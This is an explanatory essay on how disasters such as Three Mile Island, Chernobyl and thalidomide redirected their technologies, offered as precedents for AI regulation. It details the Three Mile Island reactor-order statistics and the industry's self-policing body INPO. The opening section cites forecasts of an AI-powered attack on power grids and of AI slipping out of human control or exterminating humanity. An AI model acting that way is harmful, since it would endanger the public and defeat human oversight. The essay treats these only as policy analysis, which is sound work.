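# Disasters that redirected other technologies as precedents for AI

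## How a disaster can change the course of a technology

Some disasters change the course of the technology that caused them. A reactor accident can end a country's plans for nuclear power, and a drug that injures children can lead governments to rewrite the rules for all later drugs. Other disasters, including some that killed far more people, changed little about the technology involved. This difference now interests people who work on artificial intelligence (AI), because some of them expect governments to act on AI only after something goes badly wrong.

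People who warn of an AI disaster tend to compare it to Chernobyl. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for his work on neural networks, told *The Guardian* in early November 2026 that "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". According to Landymore (2026) in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*, Hinton has in mind an AI-powered attack on electricity generation, not necessarily a nuclear accident. The attack would cause a brownout large enough to take down the financial system or power grids for an extended period. He thinks society could recover from that, and that world leaders, except Donald Trump, would take notice. He also sees a significant chance that AI could exterminate humanity, according to Kennedy (2026) in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*.

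The chief executive of a leading AI company told Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, that governments will not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", as Gardels recounts in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. The executive considered this the best case. In the worse case, governments stay out and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe comes later. Russell wants governments to act sooner. In a *Guardian* column of 17 June 2026, which the news digest AI Brief (2026) summarised in *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster*, he called for a licensing regime with minimum safety standards before companies build and release frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

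These forecasts rely on the historical claim that a bad enough accident makes governments restrict a technology. People who study AI risk call such an accident a warning shot, meaning an event that harms or alarms people enough to reveal a larger future danger but leaves society able to respond. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of such events in other fields, quotes a stricter definition that counts only global catastrophes and would exclude almost all of the usual precedents.

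*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. It defends the comparison while accepting that the technologies differ. AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and private companies lead its development. These differences are a common reason for doubting that the history of reactors or drugs can help with AI, but explaining why a policy that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI is also a useful lesson. Drawing that lesson requires knowing why the policy worked the first time, which means following each case through its steps.

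### The six cases

Three of the cases are nuclear. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after equipment failures and operators' mistakes worsened a cooling fault. Some radioactive gas and iodine escaped, and about 140,000 people left their homes, but AI Impacts lists the harm as too small to measure.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned, spreading contamination across Europe. About 30 people died within three months. The World Health Organization estimated about 9,000 further cancer deaths, a figure others dispute.

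In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the reactor cooling systems at Fukushima in Japan, leading to hydrogen explosions and a release of radioactive material. The tsunami killed close to 20,000 people. AI Impacts cites a modelling estimate that the radiation may eventually kill about 130. That is probably too few to detect among ordinary cancer deaths.

In 1957, the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. The company withdrew it in West Germany in late 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. Worldwide, the drug injured roughly 10,000 babies. Many had malformed limbs, and many died young.

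On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. This case is unusual in the set because the attacks redirected two technologies that had not caused them, airport screening and state surveillance.

The last case, gain-of-function research, has no death toll. This research gives an organism a new or stronger property, and the dispute is over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. After two laboratories produced H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to a temporary halt. The US government paused its funding for some experiments in 2014 and ordered another pause in 2025. Nobody had proved that an experiment of this kind had caused an outbreak.

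### From event to outcome

A disaster can change a technology through a series of steps. The disaster harms someone, reporters cover it, people settle on someone or something to blame, advocates propose changes, a government or an industry decides what to do, and that decision affects the field.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which is not one of the six cases, shows the whole chain. In 1989 the tanker struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. People around the world saw pictures of oil-soaked birds. The ship's owner and captain were known, so it was clear whose oil it was without an inquiry. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for years, so proposals already existed when it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Oil shipping continued, but the act phased in double hulls for tankers and kept some tankers out of the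 Sound.

The chain can break at any link. School shootings in the United States get enormous coverage and seldom change policy. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, explain this by the way people fight over a bitterly divided issue: each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem, and so denies space to the other side's solution. Blame can also land in the wrong place. Mad cow disease spread through cattle feed and had nothing to do with genetic engineering, yet AI Impacts lists it among the events behind Europe's turn against genetically modified crops. Opposition rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans added up to a de facto moratorium in the European Union. (The cloning of Dolly the sheep became public in the same years, so the timing alone cannot show how much the cattle disease contributed.)

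John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives political scientists' standard account of how problems lead to policy changes. It describes three parallel streams. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains solutions that people have already worked out. The politics stream covers who is in government, what interest groups want, and what officials take the national mood to be. When the three streams meet, a policy window opens, a short period in which large changes can pass. A disaster acts directly on the problem stream and may also affect the politics stream, but people still have to draft the legislation.

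After Hiroshima, everyone recognised the problem of nuclear technology and a detailed proposal existed, but countries could not reach a political agreement. Between 1944 and 1951, as Hatz recounts from earlier historical work, officials seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, an idea that would have looked naive a few years before. The proposal, called the Baruch Plan, reached the United Nations, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance and rejected it.

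Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely for a push that gets officials to look at a problem, which could be a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policy maker's personal experience. Birkland made the idea narrow enough to measure in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and Birkland (2018) still argues that Kingdon's version was too broad. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that causes or suggests possible harm to a particular place or community. Policy makers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw.

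Four of the six cases fit this well, although the Soviet government's silence delayed public knowledge of Chernobyl. Thalidomide fits badly because the injuries built up over several years in many countries before anyone saw the pattern. The gain-of-function pauses fit only because of the clause about possible future harm.

Events that poorly fit the definition of a focusing event matter here because some harms from AI could also build up slowly. The COVID-19 pandemic was one such event, since it was neither sudden nor confined to one area. DeLeo and colleagues counted how often the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* mentioned it and earlier outbreaks, and found that it had a profound effect on both the media and congressional agendas. But by early 2021, when they wrote, they saw little of the lesson-learning that can follow a classic focusing event. The pandemic was still under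 way, so that finding was provisional.

Research also suggests that a single shock changes less than people might expect. Windows for policy change tend to open as experience of the same problem accumulates, rather than after a one-off event. A sudden event draws attention, but it also lets the people responsible say that nobody could have seen it coming. A new law is weak evidence of learning, because many such laws just send more money to existing institutions. If accumulated experience matters this much, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are not three independent trials, because each government that reacted to Fukushima had the other two accidents in mind.

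The public reaction to an accident depends on more than the number of deaths. Slovic (1987), a psychologist, argued in *Perception of risk* that people also treat an accident as a signal of what else might happen. A train crash can kill many passengers and cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can have huge social consequences if people take it to mean that worse is on the way. Three Mile Island did no measurable physical harm but became one of the most consequential accidents in the history of its industry, although the size of its effect is harder to determine. The death toll alone is therefore a poor guide to the effects an AI disaster would have.

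### Five ways it can end

Hinton's prediction ends with leaders who "sit up and take notice". That is compatible with quite different futures for the technology:

- The field slows. Companies and laboratories build, sell or study less than they would have.
- The field consolidates, which means a shift towards fewer and larger firms.
- The activity continues on a similar scale under new rules or with new designs, as it did with oil tankers. Call this reshaping.
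- The state accelerates the technology by funding, buying or using more of it. Surveillance after 11 September is the case to keep in mind.
- Hardly anything changes, whatever politicians promised at the time.

These effects can overlap. Expensive safety rules may both slow a field and consolidate it, because a large firm can spread the fixed cost of compliance over more sales. People who speak hopefully of a warning shot usually mean one that would slow or reshape the technology. Acceleration deserves more attention than they give it, because a government that has just learned how powerful a technology is may want more of it.

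### Four features that steer the response

Many factors affect how a case turns out. Four come up repeatedly, and each has most of its effect at a particular point in the chain.

Visibility is how easily the public can see, date and picture a harm, and it affects how much news coverage the harm gets. An explosion happens at a particular time and place, and cameras can film it. The public can't see a rise in birth defects across a dozen countries until somebody has counted the cases.

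Attribution is how clearly people can trace the harm to a technology, a product and a responsible party. It links coverage of a disaster to blame. One part of attribution can be clear while another is disputed. At Fukushima, people knew immediately which plant had released the radiation, but they could still argue over how much of the fault lay with the tsunami, the operator or the regulator.

Industry structure covers how many firms there are, how they depend on one another, who their rivals are and what could replace their product. It affects which proposals get support and how a decision changes the field. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that destroy ozone, show how much a substitute can matter. The chemical industry had resisted regulation for about a decade when scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont, a leading producer, had developed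 profitable alternatives and switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. Without other products to sell, the industry would have had a strong reason to keep resisting. In 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which phases out CFCs.

State interest is what a government stands to gain or lose, in security, revenue or prestige, if the technology slows down. It matters most at the decision stage, but it can also affect the start of the chain, because a government with something to protect may hide the harm. The Soviet government did not admit the Chernobyl accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later.

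### What would have happened anyway

The easy way to measure a disaster's effect is to compare the field before and after. It is also the wrong way, or at least an incomplete one. Let $Y$ be some measure of the field, say the number of reactors that a country's utilities order in a year, and let $Y^{*}$ be the number they would have ordered had the disaster never happened. Then

$$Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}} = (Y_{\text{after}} - Y^{*}_{\text{after}}) + (Y^{*}_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}}).$$

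The first bracket on the right is the effect of the disaster, and the second is the change that would have happened without it. Suppose, for illustration, that orders fall from ten a year to two after a disaster. If rising costs would have cut them to four anyway, the disaster accounts for only two of the eight lost orders, and a before-and-after comparison overstates its effect fourfold.

In the nuclear cases, it is hard to separate a disaster's effect from trends that were already under way. No company began building a new nuclear plant in the United States for decades after Three Mile Island. But utilities had cancelled many planned plants before the accident, as AI Impacts notes, and safety regulation was already tightening.

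Nobody can observe the counterfactual, $Y^{*}$, so researchers have to estimate it, and each method needs an assumption. They can extend the trend from before the disaster, which assumes that nothing else would have changed it. They can also compare the country with a similar one that the disaster didn't affect. If no single country is similar enough, they can use synthetic control, which builds a comparison from a weighted mix of unaffected countries, with the weights chosen so that the mix closely tracks the real country in the years before the disaster. Both comparisons need unaffected countries, which are hard to find after Chernobyl because the news reached every country with a nuclear programme. For a single decision, such as passing a law, statistics are less useful than the historical record, which can show whether a bill was already advancing, who had blocked it, and what they did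 after the disaster.

A disaster may bring forward a decision that would have come a few years later, so its effect is large at first and then fades to nothing. It can also hold back a field that would otherwise have grown quickly, even though the field looks unchanged. And a disaster can cause one step in a chain of events but not the next. For example, a law might never have passed without the disaster, but the industry it governs would have shrunk anyway.

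## Three Mile Island: a decline already under way, and an industry that began to police itself

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident is a poor explanation for the end of reactor building in the United States, though people often blame it. Its effect on existing plants is easier to trace. Within two weeks of the accident, the heads of the nuclear utilities had formed a joint committee, which soon created a body to inspect all the plants.

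### The accident and its doses

On the morning of 28 March 1979, a fault developed in Unit 2, one of two reactors at Three Mile Island. Unit 1 was shut down for refuelling. A relief valve in Unit 2 opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water drained out of the reactor. The control room had no instrument that showed directly whether the valve was open or how much water still covered the core. Operators relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank attached to the cooling system. That level misled them into worrying that the system had too much water when the core had too little, and they overrode safety equipment that could have limited the damage.

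About half of the core melted, but nobody knew this at the time, as Walker (2004) explains in *Three Mile Island*, a history sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Engineers first lowered a camera into the core in 1982 and saw rubble, but they didn't find strong evidence of melting until 1985. Walker argues that officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had understood the damage in 1979.

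Very little of the most dangerous material got out. The plant released up to 13 million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of noble gases, but less than 20 curies of the 64 million curies of iodine-131 in the core. Most of the iodine dissolved in water or stuck to metal surfaces inside the building. People in the Harrisburg area received an average dose of 1.7 millirem, less than they get from background radiation in two days, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024). The highest dose off the site was about 83 millirem, roughly the same as two mammograms.

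In May 1979 a team from three federal agencies estimated that the radiation released would cause about one extra fatal cancer among everyone living within 50 miles. In 1997 researchers at the University of North Carolina reanalysed data from an earlier health study and concluded that leukaemia and lung cancer had increased. They suspected that the plant had released more radiation than officials reported. The earlier study's investigators rejected this analysis, and later work gives it little support. A University of Pittsburgh team followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant and, by 1998, had found virtually no difference between the observed and expected numbers of cancers.

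### A frightening week

Twelve days before the accident, Columbia Pictures released *The China Syndrome* in more than 600 cinemas. The thriller is about a near-meltdown at a Californian nuclear plant whose owners dismiss it as a routine malfunction. A physicist in the film warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable. Radiation is invisible, and the real plant looked much the same from outside as it had the day before, but a large audience had just seen a reactor accident portrayed on screen.

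Official statements made things worse. On Thursday 29 March, officials said the danger to people off the site was over. On Friday the governor of Pennsylvania, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave. On Saturday the chairman of the NRC, Joseph Hendrie, told reporters about a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor and a possible wider evacuation. By Tuesday another NRC official was telling them the bubble had gone. Federal and state health officials also disagreed about whether to hand out potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid gland. The federal government sent more than 200,000 bottles to Harrisburg, but the state left them in a warehouse.

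Most of this confusion was honest, because the NRC had poor information from the plant and did not know how badly the core was damaged. The NRC had taped its meetings, and members of Congress obtained the transcripts and let reporters read them. In one, Hendrie compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Shortly after the accident, 69% of local residents in one survey approved of the government's handling of it, but by the following March only 32% did. Victor Gilinsky, one of the NRC's commissioners, later thought the public had been shaken most by seeing experts who did not know what to do. This is close to Slovic's idea that people treat an accident as a signal. The radiation doses were tiny, but the events of that week suggested that nobody fully understood the reactors.

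National opinion moved too, though by how much depends on the poll. In July 1977, 69% of respondents to a *New York Times*–CBS poll approved of building more nuclear plants and 21% disapproved. A week after the accident, the figures were 46% and 41%, but some of that shift may have come before the accident, since the polls were 21 months apart. The Harris poll had a more recent baseline, from October 1978, and found that support fell only from 57% to 52%. Majority opinion reversed on having a plant nearby. In 1977 people would have accepted one in their own community by 55% to 33%, and after the accident they opposed it by 56% to 38%. Even so, 65% of Gallup respondents in April 1979 opposed closing all the reactors already running.

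### The orders had already gone

Orders for new American nuclear reactors were already weak before the accident in March 1979, and the last one came in 1978, so the accident did not end the industry's growth. Most of the figures below come from Walker.

| Period | Reactors ordered by US utilities |
|---|---|
| 1955–1965 | 22 |
| 1966–1968 | 68 |
| 1971 | 23 |
| 1972 | 39 |
| 1973 | 44 |
| 1975–1978 | 11 in total |
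| 1979 | 0 |

Before the accident, reactor orders had already fallen from a peak of 44 a year to fewer than three, more than nine-tenths of the total decline. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, including these last few.

The slump began with the oil crisis of 1973. Until then, American electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years. Growth then fell to around 3%, which meant doubling would take more than 23 years. Utilities that had planned their reactors for 7% growth had far more capacity coming than they could sell. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. By 1975 the national margin was 35%, and it stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984.

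Inflation and high interest rates also hurt nuclear plants more than coal plants, because so much of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity. The industry had caused some of its own problems too. In the 1960s, manufacturers designed reactors as large as 1,100 megawatts when nobody had yet run a plant larger than 200, and builders started work on some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished. By November 1975, utilities had postponed 122 of the 191 reactors they had planned or under construction and cancelled another nine.

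Forecasts from before the accident are useful here because hindsight can't have coloured them. In 1973 the government expected more than 1,000 reactors by the year 2000. In 1978 it expected 500 at most, and perhaps only about 200. *Business Week* warned that March that the industry might shrink dramatically within ten years or collapse altogether. These predictions mostly support the view that the decline had its own causes, but they don't show that the accident was irrelevant. The United States reached 2000 with roughly 105 reactors, so even the gloomy official figure left a gap of nearly 100 for something else to explain. (Officials had been too optimistic every time before, which may explain much of it.)

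Hultman and Koomey (2013) report in *Three Mile Island* that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The accident cannot have caused those. The cause of the other 60% is less clear, because a utility can take years to cancel a project that a slump has already made pointless. In their earlier essay, they accept that new safety rules after 1979 raised costs and delayed some plants under construction. They judge that the other pressures together mattered more for new orders, but doubt that anyone will ever measure precisely how much each contributed.

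### One decline, three dates

Part of the disagreement comes from whether people count reactor orders, construction permits, construction starts or grid connections, which follow one another over several years. Worldwide, reactors have taken an average of about seven and a half years to go from the start of construction to commercial operation, so a fall in orders takes a long time to affect the number of working plants.

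| Measure | High point | End of the line | When the trouble seems to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 44 in 1973 | Last order in 1978 | About five years before the accident |
| Construction permits | 23 in 1974 | None after 1979 until 2012 | The year of the accident |
| Plants coming on line | A second wave in the mid-1980s | Nearly all the old orders licensed by the end of the 1990s | Long after the accident |

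Utilities ordered reactors years before receiving permits for them, and by 1979 the supply of such orders was running out. The end of permits that year can therefore make the accident seem responsible for a decline that had already begun. Completed plants are misleading in the opposite direction, because growth seems to continue for years after Three Mile Island and then fade after Chernobyl, although utilities had made the relevant decisions before either accident.

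Walker's account casts doubt on Poberejsky and Gex's claim that permits ended because of a moratorium that followed a presidential commission's recommendations. The commission considered calling for a halt to construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority. The NRC did pause licensing on its own initiative, and President Jimmy Carter asked it to end the pause within six months. A pause of that length cannot explain a three-decade gap in permits, and the NRC had none to issue if no utility wanted to build.

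### The case for 200 missing reactors

Poberejsky and Gex nevertheless make the most ambitious attempt to estimate what would have happened without the accident. They use synthetic control, with a weighted mix of other countries standing in for an accident-free United States. Let $Y_t$ be the number of American reactors in year $t$, $Y_{j,t}$ the number in country $j$, and $w_j$ the weight on that country. The estimated effect of the accident is then

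$$\hat{\tau}_t = Y_t - \sum_j w_j Y_{j,t}.$$

The weights are based on the years before 1979 and stay fixed afterwards. The real and synthetic countries diverge after the accident, and the argument is that they would have continued to match without it.

| Year | Actual US reactors | Synthetic US | Synthetic minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 15 | 2 | −13 |
| 1970 | 78 | 49 | −29 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 | −3 |
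| 1990 | 114 | 199 | +85 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 | +120 |
| 2010 | 105 | 295 | +190 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 | +188 |

This is where the estimate of about 200 lost reactors comes from. Poberejsky and Gex then calculate that a larger and more advanced nuclear fleet would have prevented about 2.3 million premature deaths from air pollution. This also assumes that reactors would have become about three times as powerful, which they infer from a fall in patents on obtaining energy from radioactive sources. The patent system classes these separately from patents on reactors and power plants, so the fall is weak evidence for most of the extra capacity. The figure of 200 does not depend on this inference, but it has other problems.

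The most serious problem is that the slump in orders had hardly affected the reactor count used in the study. That count must include reactors under construction, because it gives 78 for 1970, and even at the end of 1973 only 37 American plants were running or had recently received operating licences. In the late 1970s builders were still working through the orders of the boom. The weights therefore match a country whose nuclear programme looked healthy, and the method projects that health forward without accounting for the loss of customers in 1974.

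The synthetic country also matches the real one less closely before the accident than it appears to. Between 1970 and 1980 it gained 67 reactors, while the real one gained 41. The lines meet around 1980 because the synthetic country was catching up, and it would probably have moved ahead even without the accident. As a rough check, if it had kept gaining on the real one at the same pace, it would have been 23 reactors ahead by 1990 and 101 ahead by 2020. The 2020 lead is more than half of the gap that Poberejsky and Gex attribute to the accident.

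Poberejsky and Gex leave out Belgium, Spain and Sweden, which also curtailed their nuclear programmes, because they would contaminate the comparison. This is right if those countries stopped because of Three Mile Island. But if weak demand and rising costs stopped them, they show what might have happened in the United States without the accident. Leaving them out biases the comparison towards the paper's conclusion, because most of the remaining countries, notably France, Japan and the Soviet Union, continued their programmes. Governments directed nuclear construction in these countries much more closely than in the United States, where private utilities risked bankruptcy.

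The weights on the comparison countries are a smaller, technical worry. In the standard method they add up to one, so the result is an average and can't exceed the largest country's value. The United States had by far the most reactors, which suggests that these weights add up to more than one. If they added up to three, for example, every reactor that the comparison countries built after 1979 would count as three missing American ones. The usual safeguard is a placebo test, which the paper's main text doesn't include. In such a test, researchers pretend that the accident happened in another country and check whether an equally large gap appears there.

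The accident may also have discouraged construction in the comparison countries, which would make the estimate too low. Still, the figure of 200 is better read as the gap between the United States and countries that kept building, for whatever reason, than as the effect of one accident.

Half-finished plants give Poberejsky and Gex better evidence, because a utility loses far more money by abandoning a reactor during construction than by cancelling one that exists only on paper. Utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Some increase was likely in any case, because permits had peaked in 1974 and there were now many more half-built reactors to abandon. Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, and the country had too much generating capacity. Of the 94 reactors under construction at the time of the accident,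 utilities finished 52 and cancelled 42. New safety rules were probably the deciding factor in some of the 42 cancellations, though nobody has shown how many.

Utilities were already ordering few new reactors by the time of the accident, so it could not have reduced orders much, but it probably led to the cancellation of some plants that would otherwise have survived. Its effect on later decades is harder to judge. Without it, a calmer public and less expensive regulation might have led utilities to order reactors again once the early 1980s surplus of generating capacity ended. But a 1978 law had opened the way to competitive electricity markets, in which investors carried the risk of cost overruns that utilities had previously passed on to their customers. Costs had also risen in France, Germany and Britain without an accident like Three Mile Island. A revival was possible, but there is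 no good reason to assume that orders would have returned to the level of the early 1970s.

### The Kemeny Commission

Carter announced an independent inquiry on 5 April 1979, while the reactor was still cooling. The White House kept strong supporters and opponents of nuclear power off the panel and chose John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to lead it. The panel had six months to do its work, took more than 150 depositions and reported at the end of October.

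The Kemeny Commission put most of the blame on people and organisations. It judged the equipment good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Operators had received shallow training, and dozens of alarms confused them. Above all, everyone from the manufacturer to the regulator had been so preoccupied with equipment safety that they neglected the people running the equipment.

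The nuclear industry had a warning two years before the accident but no reliable way to pass it on. In 1977 a very similar sequence of events began at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, where an operator stopped the loss of coolant by closing a second valve, and no serious accident followed. Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the Three Mile Island reactors, and the NRC both knew about the incident, but neither gave other plants an effective warning. That same year an engineer, Carlyle Michelson, drafted an analysis of how the pressuriser level could mislead operators about how much water was in the core. Both organisations received drafts, but neither considered them urgent.

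The commission made 44 recommendations, and the White House staff and the agencies involved fully endorsed 38 of them. Carter refused to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but he removed Hendrie as chairman. The NRC tightened the licensing of senior operators, placed more inspectors at plants and created an office to study operating experience. It installed dedicated telephone lines to every operating plant because it had struggled to get reliable information during the accident. From August 1980, it refused to license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. This gave state and local governments a potential veto, because they could decline to help write the plan.

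### Hostages of each other

The utilities' chief executives had formed a committee by mid-April, without waiting for Kemeny's conclusions. In 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work in January 1980 with a budget of $11 million and plans for a staff of 200. According to Walker, they had two motives. A serious accident at one plant could ruin all the companies, so a well-run company now had a reason to care about a badly run one. They also wanted to keep the government out of their management, and hoped the NRC would have less reason to step in if they improved that management themselves.

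INPO sets standards for running a plant, sends teams to inspect each one, and rates it. Experienced staff from other utilities join the inspections, so managers cannot easily dismiss the findings as the work of outsiders. On its early visits, INPO often found that senior executives did not know about safety problems in their own plants, so it reported its findings directly to them. It also set up a national academy to accredit operator training.

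INPO had no legal power to fine companies or shut down reactors, so it relied on embarrassment. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO from the inside, described meetings at which chief executives saw how every company had scored. None of them wanted to rank last in front of their peers. Rees called his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* because each company's future depended on how the others behaved. The public did not distinguish much between one utility's reactor and another's, and Congress would not either after a second meltdown.

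Utilities also had financial reasons to police one another. The NRC fined the operator of Three Mile Island $155,000, a record at the time, but cleaning up Unit 2 cost about $1 billion, and other companies in the electric power industry paid part of that bill. Federal law also made every reactor owner liable for a share of the damages if another owner's reactor caused a large enough accident. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, later began factoring INPO's ratings into its premiums, so a poor inspection could raise a company's premiums even if it had no accident.

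The NRC mattered too, although the industry had set up INPO partly to limit the NRC's role. In 1987 it emerged that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the owner's board until it replaced the chief executive and senior operating managers. Peer pressure may have led the board to act, but the government was also keeping its plant shut at the time. The case also shows a limit of self-policing, since INPO had been inspecting plants for seven years by then.

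Two other conditions made cooperation easier than in most industries. American utilities in 1979 mostly sold electricity in their own territories and did not compete for customers, so they lost little by teaching each other how to run a reactor. INPO also keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages managers to be candid but prevents the public from checking whether the inspectors are too lenient. Anyone copying the arrangement, in AI or elsewhere, would have to ask which of these conditions they could reproduce. Nuclear operators in other countries copied it after Chernobyl, through the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

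### Did it make reactors safer?

American plants ran better in the decades after the accident. In the 1970s they produced about 50–60% of the electricity they would have if they had run at full power all year. That figure was 70% a decade later and had reached about 90% by 2000. From the mid-1980s, plants also had fewer emergency shutdowns and safety-system failures, and their workers received less radiation. In 1984 Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had advised the Kemeny Commission, predicted that without great luck at least one severe accident would breach a reactor's containment within a decade, but none did in the United States.

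INPO's contribution to this is much harder to determine. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO to compare. The NRC reformed its own rules in the same years, and operators would have learned something from experience anyway. Plants also earn more money when they run for more of the year, so even executives who thought little about accidents had a financial reason to improve management.

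The lack of another meltdown also doesn't show that the industry became very safe. About 100 American reactors have run for roughly 40 years since the accident, or some 4,000 reactor-years. If the chance of a meltdown is $r$ per reactor-year, the probability of seeing none in that time is about $e^{-4000r}$, which falls below 5% only when $r$ is greater than about 1 in 1,300. The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, an average of more than about one meltdown every 13 years across the fleet, but it is consistent with an average of one every 30 years. Shutdowns and equipment failures are better evidence because they happen often enough to count, and these indicators improved consistently. INPO probably contributed to that improvement, along with the regulator, which was doing many of the same things.

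### The return of Unit 1

The NRC kept Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, shut after the accident, and the plant's owner prolonged the delay. Two shift supervisors cheated in their licensing examinations in 1981, and the operating company later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests it had falsified at Unit 2 before the accident. Local opponents also took the NRC to court to make it consider the psychological stress of a restart. They won on appeal but lost in the Supreme Court. Unit 1 returned to service in October 1985, more than six years after the accident.

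It then ran until 2019, when its owner closed it, mainly because of cost, with 15 years left on its licence. The owner, Constellation, now plans to reopen it as the Crane Clean Energy Center. It is one of three closed American plants that companies are trying to revive, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026), and two have contracts with large technology companies that will pay extra for carbon-free power for data centres. As far as anyone knows, no commercial reactor has returned to service after its owner began decommissioning it.

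The federal government has lent Constellation $1 billion for the work. In June 2026 energy regulators let the company transfer 760 megawatts of grid-connection rights from a Philadelphia plant to this one, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). In July, NRC officials told a public meeting near the plant to expect power by the middle of 2027. By late September the NRC had finished its environmental review and found no significant impact. Constellation still needed an exemption and three licence amendments, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026), but said the project was ahead of schedule and would deliver 835 megawatts in 2027. Some neighbours are still worried, according to the headline of The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward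 2027* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has criticised nuclear safety since before the accident, argues that the companies reviving old plants are not spending enough to make them safe.

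## Chernobyl and Fukushima: why countries responded differently

How badly a nuclear accident damages a country is a poor guide to whether that country gives up nuclear power. Ukraine, where the Chernobyl reactor exploded, still gets about half its electricity from nuclear plants. About 70% of the fallout landed on Belarus, which has since opened its first nuclear power station with Russian help. Germany, nearly 9,000 kilometres from Fukushima, has closed all its reactors. The Kennan Institute, a research centre in Washington, has noted the same apparent paradox in Europe, where the countries nearest Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory. These differences are easier to understand given what other fuels each country had and who was in government.

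### The fallout that reached Sweden

Chernobyl's Reactor 4 exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986, and the Soviet authorities at first told neither other countries nor nearby residents. In Prypiat, the town where the plant's workers lived, parents sent their children out to play football, and 16 weddings went ahead nearby, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Chernobyl and the price of nuclear hubris*. The authorities didn't order the town's 50,000 residents to evacuate until 36 hours after the explosion.

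The accident stayed secret for only two days because the wind carried radioactive material north and west. On Monday morning it set off radiation alarms at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, where staff first suspected their own plant was leaking. Other Swedish stations, including some built to detect nuclear weapons tests, found the same material, and the weather indicated that it came from the Soviet Union. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening in a few sentences on the television news. American spy satellites also photographed the wrecked building.

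In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet weapons plant in the Urals. The fallout came down inside the Soviet Union, and the government did not admit to the accident until 1989. Chernobyl was harder to hide because its fallout crossed the border and reached people who had the instruments to recognise it.

Chernobyl also caused damage in other countries. The British government restricted sales from nearly 10,000 farms with more than four million sheep, and some restrictions lasted until 2012 (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*). In the Soviet Union, more than 500,000 people worked on the emergency response and clean-up. Belarus was still spending 22% of its national budget on the consequences in 1991.

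### Two treaties in five months

The quickest international response dealt with the secrecy. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two binding conventions. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to warn others promptly of any accident that could send dangerous amounts of radiation across its borders. The country must report when and where the accident happened and what it knows about the release. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets out how a country can ask for experts and equipment, with the IAEA coordinating the help.

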